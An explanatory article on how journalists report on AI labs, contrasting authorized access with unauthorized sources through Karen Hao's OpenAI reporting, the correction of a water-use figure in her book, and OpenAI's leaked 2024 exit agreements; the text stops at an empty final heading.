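# Authorized profiles and independent investigations of AI labs

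## How reporters get inside AI labs, and how information gets out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, known in the field as labs, build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, including the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The people who work at these labs make most of the decisions about how to test a new model and when to hold one back, so reporters have taken an interest in lab culture. The term refers to a lab's working norms, including what it rewards, what its staff may say and how they weigh safety against speed.

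Information about lab culture reaches the public in two main ways. The first is authorized access, where a company grants a reporter, author or filmmaker entry, interviews or material. The most generous form is the embed, where the company lets them spend days or months inside the organization to observe and interview. The second is through unauthorized sources, which are people or documents that reach a reporter without the company's permission.

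### Why lab culture is hard to see from outside

Much of a lab is physically closed, even to guests. When Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article of February 2026, he found no sign outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and learned that eight of the company's ten floors were off limits to outsiders. Guards in black intercepted him when he strayed, and someone escorted him to the bathroom. A placard at the exit reminded employees to hide their badges. Lewis-Kraus thought such precautions were probably justified, since people sometimes lurk outside with telephoto lenses. But they kept him from checking some of what he heard, such as that small tungsten cubes, an office craze, sat on almost every desk on the closed floors.

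Confidentiality agreements also limit much of what lab employees can tell reporters. In June 2024, a group of employees objected publicly in an open letter, which VentureBeat printed in full under its title, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind were behind the letter. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer complained that they gave few details. The agreements may have prevented them from saying more, or they may have had little to tell.

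Some departing staff also sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids current or former employees from criticizing the company. Labs pay people partly in equity, a stake in the company's value, so a source can lose money if a story damages the company. For a time, OpenAI tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to disparage it. Reporters can't avoid these limits by relying on published research, because companies can influence that too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

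Most conversation among colleagues happens in software that the employer controls. Former employees told Stephanie Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, that everyone at OpenAI, then 3,000 people, constantly discussed work on the messaging app Slack. Such a chat archive is probably the best record of a lab's culture, but it can also help the employer find whoever leaked from it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, a summary of a report in the technology publication The Information, OpenAI's security team feeds news articles about the company into a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack and email. The program finds files or channels containing the published information and lists who could open them. The report rested on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone.

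Employees have a recent reason to take the risk seriously. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a Reuters story that KSL published as *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*. OpenAI cited a significant breach of trust and denied that it fires anyone for raising concerns. Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied being the source of a leak to The Information and wrote that the handling of their dismissal had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI has not disclosed the specifics, so an outsider cannot tell who is right. If the letter is accurate, the remaining staff cannot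 tell what the rules now allow, and people in that position tend to say less.

### Access reporting and accountability reporting

Journalists argued about inside sources long before AI labs existed. The usual terms, access reporting and accountability reporting, come from *The Watchdog That Didn't Bark* (2014), a book on the financial press by Dean Starkman, a business and investigative reporter who became an editor at the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). In an excerpt published in CJR, *The great story* (2014), Starkman defines access reporting as getting inside information from powerful people and institutions. In his account, access reporters relay what elites tell them, typically in a scoop such as news of a coming merger. Accountability reporters, he says, gather information about the powerful by talking to dissidents and looking at what institutions do, and they typically produce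 a long exposé.

His evidence came from the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 CJR searched the archives of nine large outlets, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune* and *The New York Times*, for anything that could plausibly count as a warning about abusive mortgage lenders and the Wall Street banks that funded them. It also asked the outlets to submit their best work. The hardest-hitting investigations dated from 2000 to 2003. From 2004 to 2006, when lending got much worse, the same outlets published mostly advice for consumers and investors, along with admiring profiles of bank executives. For a 2003 article in *Southern Exposure*, a small magazine, Michael Hudson spent seven months on Citigroup's subprime lending and interviewed more than 150 people, including borrowers, lawyers and former employees.

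Business journalists disputed the charge. Diana Henriques of *The New York Times* argued in November 2008 that her profession had given ample warning and that the public had not paid attention. CJR replied that the warnings concerned a housing bubble and bad loan products, not the institutions. That seems fair, but dependence on access cannot be the only reason the press stopped investigating lenders. *Forbes* and the *Journal* both ran tough investigations of lenders around 2002, when the two publications presumably needed Wall Street's cooperation as much as they did later. Outsiders were also not the only ones doing good work. A passage quoted by Talking Biz News lists Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times* with Hudson among the reporters whose critical stories were buried under executive profiles. Starkman had done both access and accountability reporting and thought both necessary. He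 considered accountability reporting more vital but easier to cut, because it is slow and expensive and it makes enemies.

People now often use the term "access journalism", usually as a criticism, for reporting that depends on its subject's continued cooperation and may soften to keep it. An authorized visit doesn't have to lead to this kind of reporting, because a magazine writer who will never need a second invitation has less reason to soften a story than a beat reporter who calls the same press office every week.

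Confidentiality agreements cut reporters off from a larger share of possible witnesses at an AI lab than at a mortgage lender. In the banking case, Starkman's outsiders included state regulators, plaintiffs' lawyers, community groups and cheated borrowers, all of whom had seen the misconduct from their own side and could talk about it. A lab's customers see its products, but hardly anyone except current and former staff has seen how the lab works.

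### How an authorized visit works

To arrange a visit, a reporter tells the company's communications office what the article is about, who it is for and what they would like to see. Sometimes the company approaches the reporter first, offering to show a research team or a new model. The communications office decides whether to grant access by weighing the publicity against the chance of an unflattering article, and it can later change its mind. In *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI, Karen Hao writes that the company's communications team withdrew an invitation to interview employees at headquarters, according to The Nation's 2025 review.

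If the answer is yes, the two sides settle the ground rules, the terms agreed before an interview or visit, covering who may be quoted, named or shown, and when. The Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024), the rulebook of a large American news agency, defines four levels of attribution. A company may also ask for an embargo or for quote approval. Suppose that a lab has quietly delayed a model by two weeks and that an employee named Ana Ruiz tells a reporter so:

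| Term | What it means | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The reporter may quote the source by name | "We needed two more weeks," said Ana Ruiz, who runs testing. |
| On background | The reporter may use the information and describe the source, but not name them | The lab needed two more weeks, said an employee involved in testing. |
| Deep background | The reporter may use the information but may not attribute it to anyone | The lab delayed the model by two weeks. |
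| Off the record | The reporter may not publish the information | Nothing appears, unless another source confirms the delay on other terms. |
| Embargo | The reporter holds the story until a set time in return for early information | Ruiz explains the delay on Monday; the article appears on Thursday at 9 a.m. |
| Quote approval | The source may clear or change quotations before publication | Ruiz's "we needed two more weeks" becomes "we took the time to get it right". |

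Definitions of "background" and "deep background" vary. State Department ground rules for interviews with American officials give "it is understood that" as a typical phrase for deep background, but also bar reporters from using the information in the story at all, which is stricter than the Associated Press definition. For background, NBCU Academy's *On the Record, Off the Record Explained by Chuck Todd* gives "a source familiar with the plans" as a sample description, which at a lab could equally describe a vice president or an intern. The Associated Press has its reporters spell out the terms before an interview and try again at the end to move material onto the record.

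The most contested practice is quote approval, in which sources clear their quotations before publication. In July 2012 Poynter (2012), a journalism institute, relayed a report that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, Bloomberg and Reuters had all allowed this for politicians and campaigns. The *Times* then told its reporters to refuse if a source demanded quote approval as a condition of an interview. Its executive editor, Jill Abramson, said the practice put control over journalism in the wrong place, according to Poynter. The Associated Press does not let interview subjects approve text or images, or see a full list of questions in advance.

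The reporter then asks to interview certain people, and the company offers some of them and perhaps others. The company can shape the article through this selection without telling anyone what to say, for example by picking ten articulate, contented people out of several thousand. A company representative, called a chaperone, often accompanies the reporter or sits in on interviews. Chaperones keep visitors away from confidential screens and find people who can answer technical questions, but their presence also means that the company hears what employees tell the reporter.

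After the reporter visits and writes the article, publications with a fact-checking department have a checker confirm names, dates and descriptions with the company. The company can correct errors and learns a good deal about what the article will say, but under rules like those of the Associated Press, it has no right to rewrite it. Labs often want a profile to appear alongside a product launch, and they usually arrange this through an embargo. The reporter gets a head start, and the company gets several articles on the same morning, all written before outside experts can try the product.

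### How an unauthorized report works

In an independent investigation, an employee may first write to a reporter whose work they have read, or a reporter may look up people who recently left the lab and write to them. Careful sources use their own phones and an encrypted messaging app, since the employer can read messages on its own systems.

The reporter then has to confirm that the source is who they claim to be and was in a position to know. A work badge, a pay slip or a former colleague can confirm the source's identity. Checking what the source could have known takes longer, because someone may work at a lab and know only gossip about the team in question. Associated Press rules also require a manager to learn the source's identity, keep it confidential and approve the material, which must be information, not opinion, and unavailable any other way. The reporter and the source agree on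 ground rules as they would for an official interview, most often on background.

Reporters next turn to documents, if there are any. Contracts, memos and chat messages record exact wording and dates that people may misremember. But documents can be forged, outdated or taken out of context, so reporters compare them with known events and ask other people whether they recognize them. When a story depends on leaked documents, the Associated Press requires reporters to explain, as far as they can, how they obtained them, and to describe the source's motive when it is relevant. These details help readers judge the story, but they also help the company narrow its search for the source. If only six people opened a memo, the company has far fewer suspects than if the memo went to every employee.

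Then the reporter looks for a second, independent source. Two people who heard the same story from the same colleague count as one source. The Associated Press routinely requires a second source when sources are anonymous. It makes rare exceptions when an authoritative figure gives an account so detailed that it leaves no doubt.

Before publication, the reporter asks the company for comment. This is partly a matter of fairness, and the Associated Press requires a real effort to reach anyone a story portrays negatively. It is also a last check on the facts, because a company that can refute a claim will usually do so. But the request also warns the company, which may then brief its staff, hire lawyers or publish its own version first. Once the editors, and often a lawyer, have approved the story, the publication decides when to run it.

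A company's reaction is sometimes the best confirmation that a leaked document is authentic. In March 2026 The Information published a long message to staff by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Such messages almost never leak, and Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, found only one earlier case. In the memo, Amodei called OpenAI's employees gullible, and he soon in effect confirmed that it was authentic by apologizing for it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*.

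### Degrees of authorization, and the case for each kind

Most substantial articles mix authorized and independent reporting. An investigation based on interviews with former employees may include a long interview with the chief executive, and a reporter invited by the company may also call people who quit. It is therefore more useful to ask how each piece of information reached the reporter than to label the whole article. Anonymity is not a reliable sign that information is unauthorized. Paid spokespeople often ask not to be named when giving official information, a practice the Associated Press tells its journalists to resist, and Kokotajlo criticized OpenAI under his own name without its approval.

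Companies also use the distinction between authorized and independent work for their own purposes. Shortly before Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advised people to read the two forthcoming books in which he had taken part. Hao told Big Think that there were three in all, so the advice amounted to a warning against hers. The other two still had value despite Altman's cooperation. One was Keach Hagey's biography of him. Ronan Farrow, an investigative reporter who later examined Altman's conduct for The New Yorker, praised both Hagey's work and Hao's in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*.

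The best argument for access is that it lets reporters watch people at work and hear them explain themselves. At Anthropic, Lewis-Kraus came across a small office shop, a fridge with an iPad attached, that the company had Claude run. Employees asked Claude for medieval weapons and used made-up discount codes to talk it into lower prices. No whistleblower would risk a job to leak that, but readers learn something from it about how the staff regard the system they are building, partly as an experiment and partly as a pet. Access also lets a reporter put an objection to the person responsible and hear a full answer, whereas a request for comment might produce two sentences from a spokesperson.

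Unauthorized sources matter because a company has no reason to volunteer what embarrasses it, and an honest employee on an official visit may not know about it. Unauthorized accounts can be skewed, since people who leave angry remember selectively and contented employees seldom call reporters. But some facts come out only through unauthorized sources. Before Farrow's investigation, the public knew that OpenAI's board had removed Altman in 2023 over alleged dishonesty, but not the particulars. Farrow said some insiders felt that the company had covered things up or deliberately left them undocumented. When nothing was written down, a reporter has to find someone who was present.

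## An invited visit to OpenAI that led to a critical article, 2019–2020

Karen Hao was early in her career at *MIT Technology Review* when her editor suggested that she profile OpenAI. She had studied mechanical engineering at MIT and worked briefly at a startup before becoming a journalist. In an interview with Cadwalladr (2026), *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, she recalled that in 2019 OpenAI seemed just serious enough for a profile, but not serious enough for the magazine's senior AI reporter. OpenAI agreed to let her embed for three days. By Hao's account, no journalist had profiled it before.

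OpenAI was changing so quickly in 2019 that a visiting reporter could reasonably ask how much of the original nonprofit was left. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit committed to sharing its research, code and patents, and it aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the learning and reasoning powers of a human mind. Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and other backers had committed $1 billion, but the lab soon needed much more to keep pace with rivals such as DeepMind. In early 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, according to the news summary *OpenAI Under Fire*, and soon afterwards it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. It had also withheld the code for GPT-2, a program that writes text, saying that people might misuse it.

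### What the visit showed her

Hao expected OpenAI to be as open and welcoming as it presented itself. Instead, she told Cadwalladr, her hosts were "really controlling" about what she could see and whom she could talk to. She thought this was normal for a company but odd for a nonprofit that claimed to be fully transparent, and it made her ask more questions.

The restrictions are weak evidence on their own. By then OpenAI was partly a company, with a large investor and unreleased research that competitors would have liked to see. When Anthropic kept Lewis-Kraus off most of its floors years later, he thought the precautions were probably justified. OpenAI's caution was worth reporting because the lab had put openness in its name.

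Hao's first meeting was with Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Her first or second question was why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem when the money could do good in many other ways. She recalled that Brockman paused for about 12 seconds. Hao considered the question easy, and she took the pause to mean that the people running the lab day to day could not explain what they were doing.

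The 12-second pause is weak evidence for that interpretation, because the question is harder than it looks and some people think before they answer. Still, a lab that was raising money on the strength of its mission might have had an answer ready. If Hao had asked by email, she would probably have received a polished answer and never known about the hesitation.

Brockman spoke more fluently about OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles. He recited it "like scripture", in Hao's phrase, which appears in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). In the charter, OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity, and it tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the charter.

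### What other people told her

The visit was only part of Hao's research. She conducted nearly three dozen interviews in all, with current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the lab and outside experts. Many of the current and former employees insisted on anonymity because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation. Although the reporting began with an invitation, the article combined authorized and unauthorized accounts.

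Hao (2020) published *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* in February 2020. She argued that what OpenAI professed in public did not match how it operated behind closed doors, and wrote that fierce competitiveness and growing pressure for money had eroded its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Employees' accounts suggested to her that the lab was "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image, and retaining the loyalty of its employees". The technology site Slashdot (2020) reprinted this passage under the same title.

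The secrecy was fairly new. In 2016 OpenAI had given outsiders full access to Gym, a set of simulated environments in which researchers train AI systems by trial and error. *OpenAI Under Fire* reports that by the time of Hao's article, the lab kept some projects quiet, had employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbade them to talk to the press. Critics also accused the lab of overstating its results. Some thought it had withheld GPT-2 to make the model seem more dramatic than it was.

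OpenAI's charter said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI. An organization that fully believed this would have less reason to race, but Hao described a lab that wanted to build AGI first. The race was expensive, and she traced much of the change in OpenAI's behavior to its search for funds. In return for its $1 billion, Microsoft became what OpenAI called its "preferred partner" for commercializing its research. Some critics saw even the cap on investors' returns as a sales pitch, since a limit of 100 times their investment suggests they might make that much.

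These findings rest on different kinds of evidence. The for-profit arm and the Microsoft deal were public knowledge. The claim that OpenAI was obsessed with secrecy and loyalty depended on employees, many of them anonymous, and a company-run tour was least likely to produce it. During her visit, Hao sat through the awkward first meeting and experienced the restrictions herself. Those restrictions became stronger evidence of secrecy once employees described the same habit, because she then had two independent reasons to believe it.

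The article also contained details that an employee might have happily shared with a guest. For example, staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive, mostly as a way to bond. Their estimates differed widely, but half the lab bet that it would probably happen within 15 years. The vote suggests that many of the people doing the work thought AGI was closer than an outsider reading the charter in 2020 might have assumed.

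Rao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who had himself criticized OpenAI, thought the article had the tone of a hit piece without a revelation to justify it. He had a point, since Hao did not catch OpenAI breaking a law or endangering anyone. But reporting on lab culture rarely depends on a single revelation, and a gap between a nonprofit's promises and its habits is itself a finding, particularly when the nonprofit asks people to trust it with AGI. The Next Web noted that Hao stopped short of dismissing OpenAI's humanitarian mission, and she herself later thought she had been "quite nice" to the lab.

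### Three years without an answer

OpenAI disagreed. Hao told Cadwalladr that the lab blacklisted her from interviewing its people after the article appeared. According to The Nation, OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years.

Hao later learned that Altman had sent staff an email about the article. As she retold it in 2026, he wrote that the piece was bad and would affect fundraising, but that everyone should concentrate on doing good work and prove the reporter wrong. A public fight would only have drawn more attention to the profile. Hao's account was a loose paraphrase given on stage six years after the event, not a quotation. If the gist is right, Altman was disputing her judgment of the lab more than any particular fact.

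Because of the refusal, Hao went without official interviews during a period that included the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, when OpenAI became the most closely watched company in her field. The refusal also shook her confidence. She was young, did not know how access journalism worked, and wondered whether she had misunderstood her job. Her mentors told her not to play the access game, because a reporter can always find another way to get information when a company stops cooperating. Hao learned to report without what she calls "front-door access".

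Cadwalladr suggested that being cut off by OpenAI was probably the best thing that could have happened to Hao. That may be true of her, as she went on to write a bestseller, but she had unusually good support. A reporter whose editor expected a weekly scoop from OpenAI might have lost the beat. Readers also lost out, because for three years one of the reporters who knew the lab best could not put an objection to its executives and print their answer.

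OpenAI had no obligation to talk to Hao, and many organizations would avoid a reporter who had embarrassed them. But its three-year refusal was a problem because it showed other reporters that they could lose access over a critical article, even one the lab had invited. Three years without access matters to anyone who covers AI for a living. Some people who cared about AI risk wanted reporters to learn this lesson. In an online discussion of the profile, one reader favored warning others publicly about Hao, partly because writers would be more charitable if they knew that they could lose invitations and information over a harsh piece.

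Hao believes this kind of pressure is still common. She told Cadwalladr that technology companies take advantage of journalism's weak finances, because many publications rely on scoops to attract readers and subscribers. Her case shows that a lab was willing to cut off a critic for years, but not whether any other reporter softened a story as a result, since anyone who did would have little reason to admit it.

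### From the article to *Empire of AI*

Hao found other ways to report on OpenAI. In November 2023, when its board fired Altman, she and Charlie Warzel wrote "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" for The Atlantic, drawing on research for a book she had already begun. In a post with the same title, the software developer Simon Willison praised the article for details he had not seen elsewhere. He thought it strongly supported one theory of the firing, that people inside OpenAI disagreed deeply about whether to bring products to market quickly or proceed cautiously.

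The board publicly complained that Altman had not been consistently candid. Both explanations could be right, but employees in a crisis tend to describe the quarrel they know best, and few would have known what the directors discussed. Trial evidence that emerged in 2026 is also relevant to the lab's early years.

*Empire of AI* came out on May 20, 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Hao interviewed more than 250 people for it, including about 90 current and former OpenAI employees. She did more than seven times as many interviews for the book as for the profile. The book also covers workers and communities in other countries. In a New York Times review quoted in Hendrix's *Decolonizing the Future* (2025), the law professor Tim Wu called it "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley."

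After a period of silence, OpenAI had by then offered Hao interviews at its headquarters, but it later withdrew the offer. Just before her book was published, Altman posted that some books about OpenAI and himself were coming out, and that he and the company had taken part in only two, one by Hagey and one by the journalist Ashlee Vance. He wrote that Hagey and Vance were trying to get things right, and he did not name Hao's book. An interview reposted in Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025) ran under a headline about why Altman "tried to discredit her book". Hao told Big Think that OpenAI had not otherwise responded.

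Oddly, given this history, Penguin Random House's page for the book credits Hao with "intimate access to the world of Sam Altman’s OpenAI from the beginning". She had such access in a sense, but for most of that time she got it from people whom OpenAI had not asked to speak.

Hao's sources told her things she would never have learned on a tour. According to people who were present, Sutskever told his team in 2023 that they would definitely build a bunker before releasing AGI. He reasoned that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology and that the scientists would need protection from them. He assured the team that entering the bunker would be optional. The Nation recounts that Hao also describes two corporate retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden figure representing a deceitful superintelligence.

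These scenes are good evidence that some of OpenAI's leaders regarded their work as dangerous and discussed it among themselves in terms they would not have used in a press release. But even when several witnesses agree on what a person said, they may not know how he meant it. Sutskever may have said "optional" as a joke, or he may have been entirely serious and added the word out of consideration. A reporter in the room could have judged his tone and asked him about it afterwards.

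*Empire of AI* won six awards, including the National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction, and appeared on the best nonfiction list described in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Apparently, none of the reviewers and prize juries who praised the book noticed for about six months that one of its most striking numbers was impossible.

### A figure that was wrong by a factor of 1,000

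In a chapter on the environmental effects of AI, Hao profiled a community in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, that had resisted a proposed Google data center. She wrote that the data center could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the entire Cerrillos population of about 88,000. She repeated the comparison in her May 2025 interview with Hendrix.

Andy Masley, who found the error, runs an organization in Washington, D.C., devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to determine how to do the most good. According to Undark (2025), he had spent months questioning common claims about AI's use of resources. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, started from a calculation in Hao's endnotes, which divided the data center's 5,329,584,000 liters a year by 5,097,946 liters, the amount that the people of Cerrillos supposedly used in 2019. He divided the second figure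 by the number of residents and the days in a year, and got about 0.2 liters per person per day. To survive, an adult needs to drink roughly ten times that much, not counting water for washing or cooking. He guessed that someone had mistaken cubic meters, each equal to 1,000 liters, for liters.

Masley was right, and Hao (2025) and a collaborator in Chile traced the error to a government document that listed cubic meters under the label "litros de agua" (liters of water). The corrected water use for the people of Cerrillos in 2019 was 5,097,946,720 liters, or about 159 liters per person per day, which lowered the ratio from 1,045 to 1.045. In November 2025 Hao acknowledged the error publicly and thanked Masley, and on December 17 she published a full explanation. Hao revised the sentence to say that the data center could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos. She accepted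 that a sense check would have prevented the error and took full responsibility.

She also corrected a second passage. Citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside, she had written that AI could consume 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Their figure was for withdrawal, the water taken from a source, much of which power plants return after use. Masley pointed out that the next sentence of the study put consumption, the water that evaporates, at about a tenth as much. She revised the passage to describe the larger figure as water use and to specify that it covers generating electricity as well as cooling servers.

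After the corrections, Hao and Masley still disagreed about her annual figure. She had based it on the 169 liters per second in Google's filing, which was the most the company would be allowed to draw. In a comment to Hao, Masley argued that data centers on average seem to use only about 20 percent of their permitted amount. His main example was a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit. Hao replied that researchers had not agreed on how much to lower the estimate for a data center that had not been built, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, had sought a 48 percent increase for three data centers in Aragon, Spain.

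Masley has the stronger argument, at least for ordinary readers. "Could use" is literally accurate, but the sentence compares a data center's maximum possible use with the residents' actual use. His own estimate isn't very solid either, since it relies on one site in a different climate. He also miscalculates 3.8 million liters a day as 1.767 billion a year, when the answer is about 1.39 billion. This error hardly changes his conclusion that the data center would have added around 3 percent to demand on the local water system.

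The original mistake came from a wrong unit supplied by a government and concerned a Google data center, so Hao's independence from OpenAI neither caused it nor protected her from it. The episode suggests that critical reporters, like friendly ones, can be too ready to believe a number that fits the story, and that sympathetic readers may not catch the error. Masley disliked the chapter's argument, which gave him a reason to do the division. He still objects to parts of it, but the day after the full correction he praised Hao for being direct and for fixing both main errors he had found.

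He could find the first one because Hao had printed her calculation. Readers cannot check the bunker story that way, so they have to rely on how many of the people present Hao spoke to and how carefully she compared their memories.

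## OpenAI's exit agreements in leaked documents, 2024

In 2023, after ChatGPT's worldwide success, OpenAI cooperated with two long magazine profiles, one by Ross Andersen in The Atlantic and one by Steven Levy in Wired. Both writers spent a good deal of time with Altman and his staff. In spring 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign contracts promising never to criticize the company. Many of the people who might have contradicted OpenAI during Andersen and Levy's reporting had made that promise.

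### Two invited reporters

For *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* (2023), Andersen visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters over several days and quoted ten people who worked for the company. In June he joined Altman for part of a tour of East Asia. He sat with OpenAI's executives at a packed event in Seoul and talked with Altman for nearly an hour in a Singapore hotel. Altman called him that night while heading to his jet.

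The staff Andersen met were thrilled by their work and somewhat afraid of it. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told him that every day its new model GPT-4 sat idle was "a day lost for humanity", and Andersen detected no sarcasm. Altman said his employees often lost sleep over the AIs they might one day release without fully appreciating the dangers. Andersen thought Altman sincerely meant to do good, but warned that protecting the public would take more than a founding charter, "especially one that has already proved flexible".

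Levy, who had known Altman for some time, wrote "What OpenAI Really Wants", the cover story of Wired's October 2023 issue. In a passage quoted in C_NCENTRATE's *North Star interview Steven Levy*, he reported that OpenAI's researchers were more excited about building AGI than about making it safe, judging by conversations in the office café. He told the interviewer that they did think about the consequences and put a lot of effort into safety, but that some people at OpenAI and other labs believed AGI had a real chance of wiping out humanity and had "decided unilaterally that it's worth the risk". He also pressed Altman for specifics about AGI and printed answers that Altman admitted were vague.

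Levy's café remark is a shrewd observation about lab culture that he could hardly have made from outside the building, but the people he was listening to still worked there.

### Why former employees were so quiet

In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike wrote only "I resigned." Outsiders wondered whether the company had forced them out or they were protesting a secret project, and former employees did not explain the resignations.

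*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published on Friday, May 17, reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or violated it after signing, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Piper had interviewed Brockman and Sutskever in 2019 and would later visit Anthropic by invitation, but this story relied on a contract that OpenAI had not meant her to see.

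Startup employees earn their equity gradually. Suppose a new engineer receives 400 units that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns after two years, she loses the 200 unvested units but would normally keep the 200 that have vested. Employees think of vested equity much like salary already in the bank, and at OpenAI, equity often made up most of their expected pay. OpenAI's exit agreement put the engineer's 200 vested units at risk too. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

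The first article named one person who had refused to sign the contract, Kokotajlo. He had confirmed publicly that he left without signing and gave up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. If so, Kokotajlo had not lost his, but he could not have known that when he refused.

Piper presented the agreement as the reason that nobody who had left OpenAI was talking, but it explains only some of what they did and didn't say. On the morning of her article, Leike wrote publicly that he was worried OpenAI had shifted away from a culture focused on safety, so either he had not signed or he was willing to risk breaking the agreement. Sutskever may simply have meant what he wrote.

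### The terms of the contract

The leaked paperwork included a letter and a separate contract called a general release. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) told the departing employee to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep any vested units. This requirement came from employees' original equity agreements. A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue, so an employee who noticed the phrase on joining had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism.

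In the release, the employee promised not to sue OpenAI and not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about it to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The non-disparagement promise had no end date. Companies often offer severance pay in exchange for such a promise, but under this contract OpenAI only let the employee keep equity that had already vested. If OpenAI could prove a breach, it could recover the equity and its legal costs.

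The employee also had to keep the terms of the contract confidential "now and forever". They could discuss them with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but were liable if any of those people talked. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. Read strictly, this version of the release made only the terms secret, not the contract's existence, though Vox eventually published three versions of the exit documents, and the wording may have varied. The distinction made little difference in practice, because a former employee who told a reporter "I'm not allowed to criticize OpenAI" would have revealed the most important term.

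This secrecy helped the arrangement last, because former employees could not warn those about to leave, and the company dealt with each departing employee separately. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the agreements had kept hundreds of former employees from criticizing the company and that many current employees did not know about them.

A court might not have upheld all of these terms. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he’s embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) noted that the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, had severely restricted such clauses in severance agreements the year before, although its decision did not cover supervisors. The release also left employees free to give information to government agencies. But to challenge the ban on criticism, a former employee would have had to go before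 an arbitrator, with millions of dollars in equity at stake and possibly OpenAI's legal fees to pay, and most people would rather keep quiet than take that risk.

### Altman's statement and the second report

OpenAI did not respond to Piper before the first article came out. A spokesperson later told her the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change in policy as they understood it. The spokesperson replied "This statement reflects reality" when she asked whether the policy had changed.

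Altman responded on Saturday, May 18. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about potentially cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity back, and apologized. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. In a message to employees that soon leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the provision dated from 2019 and the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

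Vox published Piper's second report on May 22. Former employees had given her hundreds of pages of documents, including emails in which OpenAI staff pressed people to sign. In two cases the termination papers expired after seven days, compared with the 60 days in OpenAI's own letter. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review the agreement, a company representative answered that not signing could affect their equity and added, "we're just doing things by the book". Piper asked four experts in employment and labor law whether this was standard in the industry.

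After one former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers with a different threat. If he did not sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, which are share sales arranged by the company. OpenAI's shares had no public market, so current and former staff could usually sell only in these offers. Without signing, he would keep his equity but might never be able to turn it into money. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity could therefore be true even if the company had other ways to make the equity nearly worthless. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, which did not settle what would happen to someone who refused to sign.

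To justify its position, OpenAI had cited the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled employees' equity. Piper read them and found several clauses that gave OpenAI power over former staff. Departing employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. The company could also cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and it could decide who took part in tender offers. All three signatures were Altman's, on documents dated April 10, 2023.

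A source close to OpenAI complained to Vox that documents meant to put the company's mission first had instead created several ways to retaliate against critics. Those documents appear to include OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which opens with a notice that the company's duty to its mission takes precedence over making a profit.

### What the signatures prove

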